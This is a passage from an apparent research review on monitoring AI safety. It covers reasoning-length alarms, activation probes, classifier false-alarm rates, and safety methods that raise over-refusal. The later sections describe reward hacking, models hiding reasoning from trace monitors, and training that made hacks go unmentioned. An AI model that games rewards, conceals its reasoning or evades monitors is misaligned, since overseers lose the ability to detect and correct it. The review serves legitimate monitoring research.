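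Seven computer science graduate students attempted the same task on 60 cases. Those who first studied 100 labelled examples had an average F1 of 52, compared with 57 for those who saw none. The difference is small relative to the variation between students, so the examples may not have made them worse, but they clearly didn't help. The students who saw the examples also agreed with each other less. In interviews, students said they had relied on the length of the trace, transition words and keywords such as "illegal". Some had noticed that these cues weren't consistently related to the outcome.

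This is a useful warning about human review, but it isn't a fair test of natural length. Chan, Yong and Bach fixed the thinking budget and cut the traces, so the lengths readers saw probably depended mostly on where the traces were cut.

On unfinished traces, the probe's F1 for predicting the outcome of the full trace rose steadily from about 50 at the start to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan, Yong and Bach conclude that reliable prediction requires about half the trace. That would still leave time to stop a harmful answer before the user saw it. An alarm on response length can't do this.

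All the prompts were harmful, so these results don't show whether the probe can distinguish a harmful answer from an ordinary helpful one. An F1 score for safe responses also doesn't show how many harmful responses the probe would catch at a false alarm rate low enough for a monitor on real traffic.

### Probes in production

AI companies already use probes as a first check that takes little compute. In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a full system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

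A linear probe scores every exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 checks and 500 refusals, some of which may have been justified. By the more generous of the two calculations above, the length alarm would have sent at least 373,000 exchanges per million for checking.

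The whole system used 3.5 percent as much computing power as the company's previous safeguards, and the probe accounts for very little of that. The researchers estimate that, for a 27-billion-parameter open model, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. Counting tokens takes even less computation than a probe, but the difference would save almost nothing.

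The probe's low compute use did not obviously weaken protection. Over about 1,700 hours, people trying to break the system made around 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. No single jailbreak produced detailed answers to all eight test questions. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a milder form of the same comparison problem.

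Google has deployed probes for Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When choosing thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same requests as text.

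| Type of request | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding, short | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding, very long | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
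| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's false alarm rate varied by a factor of 16 depending on the kind of harmless request, so a single rate means little without a description of the traffic. The probe also missed over 40 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The length alarm's miss rate was 37 percent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the probe detects harmful requests and the length alarm detects harmful answers. Still, low-compute monitors based on activations have serious weaknesses too.

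Kramár and colleagues reduced the error by consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. A length alarm could not easily use this design because length gives a clear result in few cases. Even with a threshold of 1,500 tokens, 14 percent of refusals exceed it.

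The most recent system comes from Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from sessions in which an AI agent used software tools. They set its threshold to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a validation set. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7 percent for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text.

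At the same setting, the probe flagged 5.4 percent of harmless sessions in the test set but only 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Most of its alarms on successful attacks came before the model began its answer.

Text classifiers still did better on single requests when false alarms had to be rare. At the stricter of two settings, the probe caught 68 percent of harmful requests and flagged 2 percent of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 58 percent and flagged 0.13 percent. In a million harmless requests, the probe would raise 20,000 false alarms and Kimi K3 would raise 1,300.

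Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed the model. With 64 users at once, it reduced the model's output speed by 4.8 percent and lengthened the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor, in addition to the four that ran the model, cut the loss in output speed to 0.6 percent.

### When the classifier reasons too

The length alarm depends on a stronger classifier to sort through its false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that reasoning can make a classifier less useful for this job. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label text as safe or unsafe and tested it with and without a reasoning trace.

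| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe text caught at a 1% false alarm rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but the classifier falsely flagged 15 percent of safe text at its default threshold. At a threshold strict enough to reduce false alarms to 1 percent, the reasoning version caught about a third as much unsafe text as the version that answered directly.

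The cause was overconfidence. After reasoning, the classifier was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so no threshold could separate them well. In one example, a user asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The classifier initially gave the request a 9 percent chance of being unsafe, but its estimate rose to 99 percent as it reasoned about scams and vulnerable viewers.

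In the million-response example, a 1 percent false alarm rate means about 10,000 false alarms. If the benchmark rates held, the direct version would catch 400 of the 1,000 harmful responses and the reasoning version 138. Running the length alarm before the direct version would lower the 400 to about 250, assuming their errors are independent.

Chegini and colleagues recovered much of the loss by averaging the scores with and without reasoning. They tested this on a different task, detecting answers that their sources don't support. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the average caught 58 percent of the errors at a 1 percent false alarm rate, compared with 52 percent without reasoning and 39 percent with it.

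### Too little reasoning as the warning sign

Too little reasoning may be the warning sign for some kinds of misbehavior, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored to earn a high score without doing the intended task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that cheating usually takes less effort than solving the problem.

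Models were trained on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. Some learned to copy the answer while writing a trace that looked like genuine work. In one trace, the model made an arithmetic error that happened to lead to the number it needed.

To measure effort, the researchers cut each trace at several points and made the model answer immediately. They plotted the average reward against the share of the trace the model had used, and took the area under the curve. In an invented example, a model that copies the answer might get average rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1 at five successive cuts, for a score of about 0.9. A model that relies on its reasoning might get 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for a score of about 0.3. A score well above the average for the same model before training suggests cheating.

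In one mathematics test, this method reached an F1 close to 100, against about 70 for a language model that read the traces. On programming problems, the method scored about 60 and the language model under 10. Trace length didn't help detect cheating. It changed in much the same way during training whether or not a model was learning to cheat, because a cheating model can write a long trace that it doesn't need.

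The evidence comes from fairly small models and from loopholes the researchers planted, so real cases may be harder to detect. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates several extra answers for each trace it checks. Wang and colleagues add that a model that habitually reasons for too long on easy problems will look as if it is cheating.

The method probably wouldn't transfer well to harmful requests. Ri and colleagues cut safety traces in a similar way and found that the outcome usually stopped changing after the first fifth of the trace, whether the model refused or complied. Most refusals would therefore look as effortless as most harmful answers. The contrast does show that unusual length is not a general sign of trouble. To catch both problems, an operator would need to watch for long responses in one case and unnecessary reasoning in the other, and a token count can't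 detect unnecessary reasoning.

### Where length might still help

A length alarm would need a separate threshold for each model. *VerbosityGuard* recommends about 400 tokens for one group of Llama models and about 1,500 for NVIDIA's. Compliant responses from those Llama models averaged 464 tokens, so an alarm set at 661 tokens would miss most of them. DeepSeek's refusals averaged 1,612 tokens, so the same alarm would flag many of them. An alarm could give a useful signal for a model that refuses as briefly as GPT-OSS-120B if its threshold were set for that model. The operator would have to reset the threshold after every update that changed how the model refuses.

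Length is also more useful after another filter than before one. If a probe has already picked out requests about weapons or cyberattacks, a larger share of the safe responses will be refusals, which is closer to the comparison that Failure-First tested. Suppose the probe flags 10,000 requests, of which the model refuses 9,000 and answers 1,000 harmfully. An alarm at 661 tokens would then have a precision of about 16 percent. An operator could also skip the compute-heavy check for one-line responses, if the model reliably refuses in one line. Legitimate security questions with long answers would still cause false alarms.

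Averaging over many responses can reveal changes that single responses can't, but averaging over all traffic is a poor way to detect them. Suppose harmful answers are 500 tokens longer than other responses and rise from 0.1 to 1 percent of traffic. The average response grows by only 4.5 tokens. A million responses a day might be enough to detect that statistically, but a slight increase in coding questions could have the same effect.

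The signal would be much clearer among requests that a filter has marked as dangerous. If 5 percent of 10,000 such requests normally receive long responses and the figure rises to 8 percent, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. The cause could be a new jailbreak, weaker refusals after an update, or more safe completions, and someone would have to read a sample of the responses to find out which.

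Length could also help to choose that sample. If ordinary answers are as short as refusals, which is a generous assumption, a reviewer who samples from the flagged responses would find 1.7 harmful ones per thousand, compared with one per thousand in a random sample. That is a small gain, and richer signals should do better. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth examining. Whatever signal reviewers use, they also need to check some unflagged responses to estimate how many harmful ones the signal misses.

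Reasoning length may be most useful as a monitor where nothing else is available. Probes require access to a model's activations, which customers of hosted models don't have, and text classifiers require someone to store or process the conversation. An outside auditor, or a company that deletes conversations for privacy, might have only a log of token counts. They could use it to decide which model, customer group or week to examine more closely, but not to identify a harmful response.

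## How easily length and hesitation can be changed without changing safety

An auditor who monitors token counts needs a given count to indicate the same risk over time. But users, developers and training can all change the counts without changing how often the model complies with harmful requests. They can change hesitation in the text just as easily.

### Users and developers

Users change response length whenever they ask for a summary, a table or a full explanation. Output format alone can reverse the response-length signal, because a harmful answer in a compact format may be shorter than a refusal that gives reasons.

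Effort settings change the reasoning trace more. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, an alarm set at 300 tokens would probably have flagged most of GPT-OSS-120B's high-effort traces and few of its low-effort ones, although the high-effort responses were much safer. OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 shows performance as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. A length alarm would similarly need a separate threshold for each level.

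Some models also adjust how much they think for each request. Claude can skip thinking on simple tasks, so a reasoning length of zero could mean that the task was easy or that the model refused without reasoning.

A developer who wants cheaper responses can train a model with a length penalty, which subtracts a little from the model's reward for each thinking token. Suppose a penalty halves all six traces in the worked example from the first section, so that they run from 100 to 450 tokens. Their order stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.78, but an alarm set at 500 tokens never goes off. The operator could fix this by lowering the threshold, but a real penalty is unlikely to shorten every trace by the same proportion. If it shortens harmful plans more than careful safe answers, the order changes and the AUROC falls, which a new threshold can't fix.

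Hiding or summarizing the trace doesn't change the token count, but it makes the count harder to interpret. OpenAI has tightened its protection of hidden reasoning to stop outsiders from training their own models on it, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). If the average count falls by a third after an update, a customer can't read the traces to tell whether the model has become more concise or has started to refuse sooner.

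### Safety methods that reduce hesitation

Ri and colleagues tested nine published safety methods on their four open models. Three of the methods intervene while the model is reasoning. SafePath adds the short opening sentence about safety described earlier. PSR pauses every 32 tokens to ask the model whether the text so far is harmful, and discards the latest stretch if the answer is yes. SafeRemind inserts a question about whether the request is harmful when the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next word.

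The developers of these methods wanted models to deliberate more about safety, but the methods mostly reduced the number of stance changes in the text. Ri and colleagues compared the counts for each method and model, first for all stance changes and then for only those that significantly affected the outcome. The counts fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons, by as much as 95 percent. The table shows the clearest cases.

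| Model | Method | Stance changes per trace | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 1.20 | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | PSR | 0.64 | 86.9% | 6.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | None | 0.66 | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | PSR | 0.03 | 32.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | SafeRemind | 0.14 | 33.3% | 70.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | SafePath | 0.12 | 31.9% | 71.9% |

In Qwen3-8B, PSR nearly halved the number of stance changes but barely changed either error rate. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the three methods led to nearly identical behavior, although SafeRemind traces had almost five times as many stance changes as PSR traces. Part of PSR's effect may come from deleting passages that the model has classified as harmful. That doesn't help a monitor, which would have access only to the remaining text.

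These methods also usually increase over-refusal. In Phi-4-Reasoning, harmful compliance fell by about 15 percentage points, but over-refusal rose by more than 30. Olmo-3-7B-Think showed a similar pattern, and the effects on the other two models were smaller. SafeRemind on GPT-OSS-20B was one notable exception to the loss of deliberation. It raised the number of stance changes that affected the outcome from 0.09 to 0.13 per trace, though harmful compliance fell by only 5 points and over-refusal rose by 4.

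A monitor calibrated before such a change would give misleading results afterwards. In the 18-model study described earlier, traces that weighed both sides were more likely to end in refusal. PSR almost eliminated this hesitation in Phi-4-Reasoning, yet the model refused 71 percent of harmless requests. An operator who relied on the earlier pattern might wrongly conclude that the model had become reckless.

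The other six methods retrain the model, and their effects on behavior were larger and less predictable. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safe responses, cut harmful compliance in Qwen3-8B from 87 to 31 percent but raised over-refusal from 6 to 45 percent. STAR-1, which trains a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, raised harmful compliance in GPT-OSS-20B from 27 to 72 percent and cut over-refusal from 45 to 15 percent. Imitating these examples may have displaced some of OpenAI's safety training. None of the nine methods reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any of the four models.

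Retraining didn't reliably make the traces more deliberative either. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train on the model's own traces, reduced stance changes of every kind. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from other sources, reduced stance changes overall but left those that affected the outcome about as common as before. They also lowered the AUROC of the first-token probe by an average of 0.11, so an operator who monitors activations instead of text would have to recalibrate too.

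R1-ACT shows how length could become a better warning signal while the model gets worse. The method trains models on 959 harmful requests, each paired with a short trace that labels the request harmful and states that no further consideration is necessary. Ri and colleagues did not report trace lengths for R1-ACT, but a model that imitates these examples should reason less before refusing, which would make its refusals easier to tell from compliance by length. Yet R1-ACT raised harmful compliance in three of the four models and over-refusal in all four.

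### How much control models have over their traces

The changes described so far can all happen without a model hiding anything. A model that could deliberately control the length or wording of its trace would be even harder to monitor, and researchers have begun to measure that ability.

Early results suggested that models have little control over their reasoning traces. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* cites work by Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) in which no model scored above 15.4 percent for this kind of control. In the paper's own test, described earlier, five of seven models kept reasoning when told not to. However, some of those models may always open with a trace because of how their developers trained them or how the hosting service formats the prompt. The test also can't show whether a model that has to write a trace could choose to write a shorter one.

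OpenAI runs a similar test in which a user asks the model to follow particular rules in its reasoning. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi reports that GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on it than earlier models and that none of the models did well. OpenAI considers low scores good for monitoring. As thezvi points out, a model could score badly because it can't reshape its reasoning, or because it gives little weight to users' instructions about its reasoning. Only the first would protect a monitor from a model that had its own reasons to hide something.

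The 15.4 percent figure is not a safe upper limit. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, describes Gemini 3.1 Pro's control over its reasoning trace as very strong, and higher than that of any other model available at the time. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

Newer evidence suggests that models are gaining more control over what appears in their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over traces of tens of thousands of words, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The models were following explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figures for how often they do anything similar in ordinary use. Its report *Evidence & Trends in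 AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase models' control over their reasoning traces. It also found that better base models and some architecture changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through the trace to become harder as models improve.

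For an alarm based on reasoning length, a model's ability to reason without writing may matter more than its control over what it writes. A model can leave a topic out of its reasoning trace without using fewer tokens. But the argument for treating long reasoning as a warning sign assumes that a model needs text to plan a harmful answer. If more capable models need less text for the same plan, the difference in reasoning length between compliance and refusal will shrink, even if no model tries to conceal anything.

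### Training against a length alarm

If a developer penalizes a model during training whenever it triggers a working warning signal, the model will probably trigger the signal less often but comply with harmful requests about as much as before.

Suppose graders award 1 point for an answer they consider safe and helpful and 0.1 for an unnecessary refusal, and the developer subtracts 0.2 if the trace exceeds 500 tokens. Suppose also that the graders mistake a harmful request for a harmless one. The alarm could add something only in cases like this, because the graders already penalize any harmful answer they recognize.

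| What the model does | Graders' score | Length penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer after 800 thinking tokens | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Same answer after 450 thinking tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal after 200 thinking tokens | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Training favors the second row. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the harmful answer with the shorter trace still gets the highest reward. The alarm measures only length, so the easiest way to avoid triggering it is to shorten the trace without changing the answer.

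Harmful compliance is rare, which makes this worse. If the training prompts came from real traffic, almost all of the penalties would fall on harmless answers and teach the model to write less in general.

The DeepSeek models became much safer when researchers removed their reasoning traces, but their compliance with jailbreaks dropped sharply only when almost no trace was left. Pressure to reason less might therefore make a model safer, but a model trained against an alarm set at several hundred tokens could keep its traces well under that threshold without making them short enough to change its behavior.

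No published study appears to have trained a model against a length alarm for harmful requests. The closest evidence concerns the wording of traces and comes from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes. Google analyzed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on the text of the trace. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while hacking-related words in its traces fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

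If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Those mentioned in the trace fell from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the traces would have seen a decline of about a tenth while hacking became more common. In a comparable run where the training had no access to the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training pressure on the trace caused the drop.

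Length may be even easier to train away than wording, because a model can shorten its trace and still say everything important. Developers can also select against the signal by accident, either by penalizing long traces to save money or by choosing between versions of a model partly by how rarely they set off the alarm. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile and urge developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

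Some of this damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. It doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to avoid one. The extra training made three models with degraded traces easier to monitor, including one whose earlier training had compressed its reasoning and another that had been trained against a monitor. In models with intact traces, it also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. However, the reward depends on what a trace reveals about the answer, and a short trace that openly states a harmful plan can reveal as much as a long one. The method could therefore make the content of traces useful again without making their length more informative.
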